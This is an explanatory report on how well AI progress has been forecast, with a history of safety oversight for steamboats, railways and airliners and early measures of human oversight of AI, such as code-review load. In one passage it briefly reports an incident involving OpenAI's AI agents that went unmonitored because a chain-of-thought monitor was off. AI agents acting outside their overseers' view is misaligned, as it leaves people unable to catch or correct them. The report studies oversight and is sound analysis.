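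Part of this gap exists because the two sides measure different people's time. METR's figures are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam accepts that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, the unexplained gaps shrink to factors of about three and four, or roughly two doublings. The long horizons on METR's side are also projections. The highest 80 percent horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That probably understates the gap, since OpenAI's staff were likely using more capable models by October.

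A fixed gap would only delay the forecasts, because even a hundredfold gap is about seven doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have if METR's trend had continued.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check over a longer period. If each band of tasks stands for a single length in the middle of the band (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's kind of curve gives these horizons:

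| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is a doubling about every five months and well within the range of METR's own doubling times. The 80 percent horizon hardly changed. So the dispute may depend partly on which success rate people choose. With only two bands the calculation is fragile, especially for the 80 percent figures, which extend the curve to much shorter tasks than OpenAI's numbers cover. (The exact match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment.)

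Reliability on short tasks could plausibly improve slowly for at least two reasons. Some short tasks fail because the request was unclear or the AI lacked background knowledge, and the ability to do longer tasks doesn't fix that. Researchers may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate even if the AI would now do last year's work much better. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

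For oversight, the 80 percent horizon is probably the more useful of the two. An employee who gives an agent a hundred 16-minute tasks should expect about 20 failures, and unless something else reveals which ones failed, somebody has to check all hundred.

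## Forecasts of AI and how they scored

People forecast AI in five main ways. They extend trends, survey experts, ask superforecasters (generalists with an unusually good record of predicting world events), pool a crowd's guesses on a platform such as Metaculus, or model the causes of progress, such as computing power and research effort. Nearly all the forecasts that anyone has scored were made no more than about three years ahead.

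A model of causes is most useful where there is no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that trends work well for tasks AI can already do a little, but that for tasks it can't do at all, forecasters should start from the human brain. Developers can already afford about as much computing as a brain uses, but they lack a good enough learning algorithm. He estimates that finding one by blind search, as evolution did, would take at most 10^45 calculations, and that developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. If the amount needed is equally likely to lie at any power of ten in between, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the remaining 15 or more powers of ten, which gives a roughly 20 percent chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this in case the model is wrong, then argues that the real chance is significantly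 higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing. The estimate depends nearly entirely on the assumption about how much computing is needed, which nobody can test yet.

### Maths and programming

In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. The best AI score on MATH, a set of contest math problems, was then 6.9 percent, and the forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 percent by 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 percent, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

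Google published that result on the day the question closed. Until then the record had been 7 percent, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), so a day earlier the same forecast would have been a little too high. But the timing doesn't excuse the forecasters. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record, to predict MATH scores for 2026, and even for that later date it gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3 percent.

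The contest covered three other benchmarks. AI scored about 68 percent on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, compared with a forecast of 57 percent. It did slightly better than expected at understanding video and slightly worse at recognising images altered to fool it.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 experts and superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across the olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. But superforecasters were too optimistic about machines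 that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Their median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes captured, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The institute's later panel also underestimated AI at programming. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent after the survey closed. There were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so the score is weak evidence that five years of expected progress came at once. One reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and had solved three different problems between them. The panel has since forecast METR's time horizon (Forecasting Research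 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*), and METR's shortage of long tasks could make those forecasts hard to score too.

### A survey about 2025

People who followed AI closely did better. AI Digest surveyed 421 of them around the end of 2024. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened. A range in the second column means that OpenAI's o3 model raised the score while the survey was open.

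| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60–0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55–71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
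| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On Cybench, Epoch AI thinks some people went wrong because they didn't extend the existing trend and simply reasoned that the benchmark was hard.

Forecasters predicted higher scores on SWE-bench than AI models achieved, and faulty problems in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch AI doubted this, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a flawless programmer might have scored only about 84 percent.

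The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure. The three companies' real total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew 4.8-fold.

None of the questions covered how well people could check AI's work. The closest was about public concern, which rose far less than the forecasters expected.

### Forecasts that ran ahead

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

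Driverless cars have a similar history. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in 2025, with an employee in the car. One reader of an AISafety.info article complained that every year since 2015, Musk had promised full autonomy within a year. Musk also predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* rated that forecast mostly false.

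AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four misses among five settled forecasts, but the site deliberately collects the boldest and best-known ones. At least one of the misses, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, looks as if it was just early. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

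Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, a reader who expected it in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most.

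### AI 2027 and its grades

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, so they expected progress to be slower than in the scenario.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, it divides the speed of real progress by the speed in the scenario, so 1 means on schedule. The overall result was about 0.65. The scenario had the top score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

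The grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, and a plain average of all 15 gives 0.75. The group averaged by category instead, to give computing less weight. Because its published chart contained an error, the group also gave two grades for the time horizon, 0.66 against the published curve and 1.04 against a central curve from the model behind the scenario. The lower grade is fairer because readers saw only the published curve.

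The scenario's crucial year runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, those events would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from December 2027 to mid-2029.

Progress then picked up, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also forecast when the "automated coder" would arrive, a system that an AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in August he moved it to November 2027. Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

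One of their simpler methods uses the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, U, and assumes that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals of D months:

months to go = D · log₂((U at automation − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up, U, was 2 now and would be 20 at automation, and that U − 1 doubled every 5 months (D). U − 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In the next table, only the present speed-up changes.

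| Speed-up now | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| 2× | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4× | Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |

METR thought its study understated the speed-up, and staff surveys probably overstate it. Forecasters who assume the same trend can therefore still differ by twenty months because they disagree about how large the speed-up is now.

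### The move to 2027

On 10 November the group changed its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is a higher bar than the automated coder, since a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up such a system. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

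The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the group infers that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. But even the most aggressive version of the group's August model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model failed badly within three months or METR's estimate is too high. The group assumes the model was wrong. That may be right, but METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were only a factor of 1.3.

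Several other calculations support the new date. Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and adjusting the full model to match the 1.7 gives February 2027. Several of these calculations start from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In August the group found it somewhat encouraging that three methods agreed, but new evidence soon overturned the result.

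Zvi Mowshowitz also shortened his timelines, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

### Too low on benchmarks, too early on everything else?

These cases suggest that people underestimate AI's short-run scores on named benchmarks but expect deployment or general human-level ability too early. The evidence that they underestimate benchmark scores is fairly good. Of the 14 forecasts of AI test results in Steinhardt's first contest, the tournament, the programming question and the 2025 survey, ten were too low, two were about right and two were too high.

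They aren't 14 independent tests, though. MATH and MMLU each appear twice, and anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all four of the tournament's AI questions. The survey for 2025 had errors in both directions. Simon and Newell's chess forecast concerned a well-defined test but was thirty years too early.

The record on human-level AI is misleading for a different reason. Until such AI exists, the only forecasts of its date that can be scored are those that were too early. A prediction of 2025 has already failed, but a prediction of 2050, the median among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts who assume it arrives this century, can't be scored yet. Erdil mentions a 2012 estimate by Robin Hanson, who asked AI experts how far the field had come in twenty years and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. If that estimate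 is far too late, the record won't show it until human-level AI arrives.

The same effect makes benchmark forecasts look too low. The panel's forecast of 33 percent for 2030 already counts as an underestimate, while a forecast of 90 percent couldn't be shown to be too high until 2030.

Forecasts of deployment have been wrong in both directions. Driverless taxis arrived later than expected, but revenue was almost double what the survey's forecasters expected. The difference between tests and ordinary work may matter more. In Naam's comparison, the original *AI 2027* curve overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold, though he accepts that its creators had warned of a large gap.

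Several results also depended on how the questions were worded. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of dangerous capabilities, so nobody could settle the survey's question about it. Steinhardt's MATH question excluded calculators, and its rules on training data disqualified a method that would have added about 10 points in 2023. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra says she concluded that AI had got a paper into a top mathematics journal, contrary to her prediction, but then found the case more ambiguous than she had thought.

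### Has anything beaten a trend line?

The most direct comparison comes from the 2022 tournament, where the forecasts looked two to three years ahead. Individual experts and superforecasters did worse than both a simple extrapolation and an assumption that nothing would change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the extrapolation. These results cover all 38 settled questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, so they don't establish which method is best for AI. Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate on MATH, for example.

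Forecasters have sometimes done better than a crude trend over one year. In July 2022, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd forecast the score on the MATH benchmark for June 2023, and both were close to the actual 69.6 percent. Repeating the previous year's gain would have given about 94 percent. But this is only one question, and a line through two points is a weak baseline.

Extending longer trends has predicted one measure of AI well and another badly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated, from data to December 2025, that its Capabilities Index was growing by about 15 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate gives 166 for September 2026, and the actual best score was 167. For METR's time horizon, Cotra calculated in January 2026 that the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached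 about 12 hours within weeks. Todd's "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 also underestimated progress. A forecast of acceleration could have been more accurate than these trends in 2026, but Kokotajlo and colleagues expected it in 2025 and overestimated progress.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. The contest covers many kinds of world events, so winning it doesn't show that these systems can predict AI progress better than a trend line.

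Very few AI forecasts spanning ten years or more can be scored, because AI benchmarks rarely stay useful that long. One exception is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second and combined this with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. Even if he is right, one correct date among the many that people have named would be weak evidence for his method.

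## Steam boilers, railways and airliners: how oversight grew

Nobody has measured human oversight of a technology for long enough to plot a trend. Accident records and laws are the best substitute, and they show how people brought steamboats, railways and airliners under control. In the next table, an effective law is one that compelled the use of a working remedy for a common cause of death. Deciding which laws qualify is partly a matter of judgment.

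| | Steamboats (US) | Railways (Britain) | Airliners (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | 1820s | 1830s | 1930s |
| Early accident that alarmed the public | 1824: boiler explosion in New York harbour kills 13 | 1830: train kills a politician at the opening of a line | 1931: crash kills eight, including a famous football coach |
| First national safety law | 1838 | 1840 | 1926 |
| First effective law | 1852 | 1889 | 1958 |
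| Years between the two laws | 14 | 49 | 32 |

### Two steamboat laws

Steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries used high-pressure boilers, which sometimes exploded and killed dozens of people at once. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines counts of explosions with estimates of how far people travelled. The next table groups the paper's yearly figures by the law in force and leaves out 1838, when the law changed.

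| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, no federal law | 26 | 222 | 50 |
| 1839–1852, first Act | 9 | 92 | 111 |
| 1853–1860, second Act | 2.3 | 28 | 72 |

Deaths per year doubled in the middle period because people travelled much more, even though each mile had become safer. The risk per mile was then close to that of American cars in the mid-1940s.

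Several states had passed inspection laws from 1826 onward, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these covered only travel within each state. Congress acted after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed about 150 people. Its first Act, passed within eleven weeks, required federal judges to appoint boiler inspectors but set no standard for inspections. The inspectors' only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. Most just looked at the boiler, which couldn't reveal whether it would hold. Congress had also barred anyone with a financial interest in making steamboats from serving as an inspector, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, points out that this excluded many of the people who understood steamboats.

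The Act also made it easier to sue owners after an explosion, but few people did, partly because many owners had too little money to pay.

Even a conscientious inspector in 1838 would have lacked basic knowledge of why boilers exploded. Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. Federally funded researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had blown up test boilers in a quarry and disproved this, but the institute printed only 500 separate copies of their report. A government summary in 1849 was printed in 10,000 copies.

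The second Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1852, required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. It capped the working pressure, required a safety valve in a locked case so that crews couldn't tamper with it, and made engineers and pilots pass an examination. The government now paid the inspectors, a change that western boat owners had wanted. The Act also barred officials from issuing papers to a passenger steamboat until the boat complied.

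Langlois and colleagues found that the second Act clearly reduced explosions, while the first had no statistically significant effect. The finding about the first Act is open to question because it assumes that safety was already improving steadily. The yearly figures show no improvement between 1833 and 1838, when there were about 23 explosions per billion person-miles. In the six years after the Act, the rate was about 10. Better engines and the Franklin Institute's findings may explain the drop, but the Act may have helped too.

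Langlois and colleagues estimated that if the trend before the second Act had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853, and the rate would have fallen by about 12 percent a year. The actual rate in 1853 was 2.2, which the earlier trend would have taken another 11 years to reach. But the rate was still 2.2 in 1860, when the earlier trend would have been only about four years from reaching it. This suggests that the Act produced one large improvement but didn't make the rate fall faster in the long run. Some of the improvement also came from equipment that spread just before 1852, such as pumps that kept boilers filled while a boat was at the dock.

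The remaining weakness was enforcement, which Congress had left to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana* left Vicksburg with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers just released from prison camps. The boiler exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 people, about three times as many as died in all the explosions on western rivers from 1853 to 1860. In 1871 Congress put inspection under a central authority and let inspectors limit passenger numbers.

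These laws didn't cover boilers on land, where insurers did much of the inspecting. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. It lost money when one exploded, whereas an inspector under the 1838 Act kept his $5 fee even if the boiler exploded. Massachusetts adopted detailed boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. Other states wrote different rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers drew up a common code in 1914 and published it in 1915, and states gradually adopted it. It is hard to say how many lives the code saved, because steel was also improving and factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors.

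### Railway inspectors who could only advise

Britain appointed its first railway inspectors in 1840. According to the Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), in 1842 they gained the power to delay the opening of an unsafe line, and in 1871 they gained formal powers to investigate train accidents. But once a line was open, they could do little except recommend improvements. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book) denied them "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company".

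The inspectors knew how to prevent two common kinds of accident. On many lines, staff kept trains apart by waiting a set number of minutes before letting the next one leave, which failed if the first train broke down. One remedy was the block system, in which staff divide the line into sections and let only one train at a time into each. The other was a continuous automatic brake, which works on every carriage and comes on by itself if the train breaks apart. In 1877 the Board of Trade, the government department in charge of railways, urged companies to agree on such a brake. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, mentions hundreds of accident reports that repeated this advice over the next twelve years.

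Ministers had a serious reason for not giving orders. The Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in 1879, killing all 75 people on a train, and some people wanted inspectors to supervise bridge building. Warburton's *The Railway Inspectorate* quotes the minister, Joseph Chamberlain, who replied that this would replace the engineer's real responsibility with "the unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office". He worried that engineers would take less care if an official had to approve their work.

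On 12 June 1889 a train full of Sunday school children and their families stalled near the top of a slope outside Armagh, in Ireland. Staff divided the train so that the engine could pull it the rest of the way in two parts. The brake was not automatic, so it stopped working on the ten detached carriages. These rolled back a mile and a half into the next train, which had left about 20 minutes after the first. The Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* reports 78 dead and 260 injured. Its investigator concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision, and that the block system would have made it much less severe.

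The block system had been compulsory on new lines for years, but the line at Armagh dated from 1864. A member of Parliament said the company used the system on only 23 of its 518 miles of track (Hansard, July 1889). English companies had done better, with about 60 percent of their rolling stock already fitted with brakes that met the Board of Trade's conditions. Another 22 percent had unsuitable brakes, and 18 percent had no continuous brake.

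The Irish Statute Book dates the resulting Act to 30 August 1889, eleven weeks after the accident. The Act let the Board of Trade order companies to adopt the block system and automatic brakes, and to connect points and signals so that staff could not set them in conflict. McNally's *A runaway disaster* quotes a railway history as saying that serious accidents caused by inadequate brakes then ceased. This is a historian's judgment, not an accident rate, but it concerns a failure that the Act directly addressed.

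Oversight of railway workers' safety took longer to develop. Accidents killed 788 workers in 1874 and 734 in 1887, and inspectors had no legal power to investigate accidents to staff until 1900. Yearly deaths had fallen to 372 by 1920 and were down to 4 in 2014–15.

Safety kept improving long after the basic laws were in place. In 1983, 69 people died on Britain's railways, not counting trespassers and suicides, or about 55 per billion passenger journeys. In 2014–15 there were 14 deaths, or about 5 per billion. These figures imply that the risk halved about every nine years, though comparing two single years gives only a rough estimate.

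### Airliners and a trend that held

In the United States, federal officials began licensing pilots and aircraft under a 1926 law, before airlines carried many passengers. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. They were outside the areas where controllers kept aircraft apart, so each crew had to watch for other planes. Two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, followed in the spring of 1958. That August, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act, which created a single agency (now the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA) to manage the airspace for civil and military aircraft.

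Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding for successive periods since 1968. The next table takes their figures from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* and adds the average yearly decline between the midpoints of one period and the next.

| Period | Boardings per death | Yearly fall in risk since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | – |
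| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 7% |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 5% |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 7% |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 10% |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 7% |

The risk halved about every nine years. Someone who extended the average rate of the first four periods at the end of 2007 would have forecast one death per 5.3 million boardings for 2008–2017 and one per 8.9 million for 2018–2022. The actual risk was about a third lower both times. She would still have done better than FlightGlobal, which once reported that improvement in airline safety had stopped in 2003, because the following decade had the fastest improvement in the series.

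This trend measures how often people died, and oversight is only one reason for the decline. Engines also became more reliable, and planes gained equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. Barnett says his figures don't explain why deaths fell (MIT News). They also start ten years after the 1958 Act, so they can't show its effect.

Countries did not benefit equally. In 2018–2022 the risk in the least safe group of countries was 36.5 times that in the safest group. The least safe group's risk would have to halve about five times to match the safest group's, which would take about 47 years at the worldwide rate of improvement.

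A single year's death toll is weak evidence of a trend in airline safety. *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* (Learmount, 2026) reports that 420 people died in airline accidents in 2025, compared with a recent average of 276, but more than half of them died in one Air India crash.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

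The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's planes. One advantage was that they knew the designs better than the agency's own staff did. But Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for assessing it didn't know. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying until after the second crash, and grounded them only once China and many other countries had done so.

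Nobody could have seen this weakness in the accident figures. In 2017, the year the 737 MAX entered service, only 12 people died in air travel worldwide. Accident rates reflect the oversight of planes designed years earlier, so they can keep improving while oversight of new designs gets worse. The long-run improvement continued even with the two MAX crashes included.

### Steps after disasters

Legal powers over these technologies grew in steps, usually after a disaster. Congress passed its second steamboat law 33 days after the wreck of the *Henry Clay* on the Hudson killed at least 70 people. Parliament legislated eleven weeks after the Armagh rail disaster, and Congress did so about two years after the Grand Canyon airliner collision.

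The dates of earlier laws were not enough to predict the next one. British inspectors gained important powers over railways in 1840, 1842, 1871 and 1889, at intervals of 2, 29 and 18 years. Disasters would have been a better guide to when a law would follow, but still an unreliable one. The Tay Bridge collapse killed nearly as many people as the Armagh rail accident, but it did not lead the government to take charge of bridge design.

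For Armagh, unlike the Tay Bridge, inspectors had a specific remedy to recommend, and most English trains already had it. People could have checked this beforehand. Parliament only had to force the remaining companies to adopt the remedy. After the Tay Bridge collapse, the proposal was for officials to judge every new design, which required far more expertise.

Safety equipment spread more gradually than legal powers did. Companies fitted automatic brakes to thousands of carriages before the law required it, and steamboat builders kept improving their boilers between the two Acts. Deaths per mile in American cars fell by about 70 percent between the mid-1920s and 1967, before federal safety standards for new cars took effect. A forecaster could reasonably have extended trends like these for a few years, but could not have used them to predict when governments would act.

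### Too early or too late

Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that slow technological change used to give regulators time to catch up. One of its examples is the spindle of the early Industrial Revolution, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe.

Steamboats support this argument only in part. Travel on the western rivers more than tripled in the 14 years between the two Acts, so Congress did fall behind as the number of lives at risk grew. But the standard engine had matured by the end of the 1830s, and a rule written for the boilers of 1838 would still have suited those of 1852. Congress had time to catch up because the design had settled, even though use was growing quickly. A technology that doubled in capability every year would improve about 16,000-fold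 in 14 years, and its regulators could hardly expect the same rules to fit throughout.

Regulating a technology early also carries risks. In 1865 Britain limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, which frightened horses and filled narrow lanes. In 1878 it dropped the national requirement for a flag and let the person walk closer to the vehicle, but it kept the speed limits until 1896. By then they were holding back cars that weighed about a ton. The law was partly the result of lobbying by railway companies and the operators of horse-drawn carriages, and not only of a failure to foresee cars.

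David Collingridge described the general difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people have invested in it or depend on it that change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. He advised choosing technologies that people can correct later at a reasonable cost.

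The 1838 steamboat law fits the early half of the dilemma, since Congress acted before most people understood why boilers exploded. Railways fit the late half less well. The companies resisted for years, but Parliament could still overrule them, and they could add brakes and signals without rebuilding their lines. How hard it is to make a correction late therefore depends a good deal on whether people can add the remedy to what already exists.

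### Reasons for optimism, and their limits

All three technologies eventually came under workable oversight. In each case the first law was weak or incomplete and companies often resisted a stronger one, but travel still became much safer. A poor first attempt at regulation is therefore weak evidence that oversight will fail permanently.

But people chose these examples after learning how they turned out. Historians of safety write about steam boilers and airliners, just as researchers on costs collect data about products that succeeded. The United States did not ban leaded petrol for cars until 1996, although workers who made the additive died in 1924 and scientists warned that the exhaust would poison the public. Passenger airships never became safe enough, and airlines gave them up after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Adding such cases would lower the success rate, but there is no agreed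 list from which to calculate it.

Regulators also learned from accidents, which were small enough for society to survive. By one estimate, steamboat explosions killed 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. After each explosion, other boats kept running and investigators had more evidence. This way of learning is useless against an accident so large that nobody gets a second attempt, and even in much smaller accidents the harm outweighs what is learned.

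Boilers and brakes also obeyed fixed physical laws, so an inspector who saw a boiler hold one and a half times its working pressure had good reason to expect it to hold normal pressure the next week. Software makes such inspection much harder. With the 737 MAX, Boeing could greatly change the plane's behaviour without changing how it looked.

Much of the decades-long delay in oversight was avoidable, so it is a weaker objection than it first appears. British inspectors had been recommending automatic brakes for at least twelve years before the Armagh rail disaster, and Parliament required them eleven weeks after it. People who want faster oversight can therefore help before a disaster by finding remedies, testing them and persuading some companies to adopt them. This might not be enough. Steamboat inspectors had a good test for boilers from 1852, yet in 1865 a boat left port with a boiler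 that everyone responsible knew was damaged.

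## Human oversight of AI as measured so far

No measure of human oversight of AI has a long enough record yet to extend with much confidence. The best one covers 28 months at a single software company. Most others began in 2026 or consist of isolated announcements, whereas METR's time horizons go back to models from 2019.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, find no common understanding of what human oversight involves, and propose judging it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Chan and colleagues use a definition that depends on people's understanding and control. If a company stopped reading the code its AI writes and nothing went wrong, oversight would be as good as before by the first standard but would have nearly disappeared by the second.

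### Staff and budgets

Money and people should be the easiest part of oversight to count, but the public figures come from scattered announcements that cannot support a trend. In 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the task force that became its AI Security Institute (AISI). The same year, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it dissolved the team ten months later.

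Even a proper count of safety staff would measure only the capacity for oversight, and that capacity can go unused. In 2026 OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running during an incident involving the company's AI agents. OpenAI said the system would probably have caught the incident, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

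### Code review

The best data come from code review, in which one programmer reads another's changes before they go into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year with the help of AI. Submissions per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

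The number of reviewers at the company grew by a factor of 1.5 while total submissions grew by a factor of 3.1, so the load on each reviewer doubled. If each developer's hours for review had stayed fixed, the time per submission would have fallen to 1/2.09, or about 48 percent, of its earlier level. The median submission also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the time per line would have fallen to roughly 27 percent.

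The company coped mostly by automating reviews. The share of submissions with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The next table converts these shares into numbers of submissions, assuming the shares and the totals cover the same months.

| Per 100 submissions in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
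| All submissions | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more submissions than before, but about nine times as many had no human review at all.

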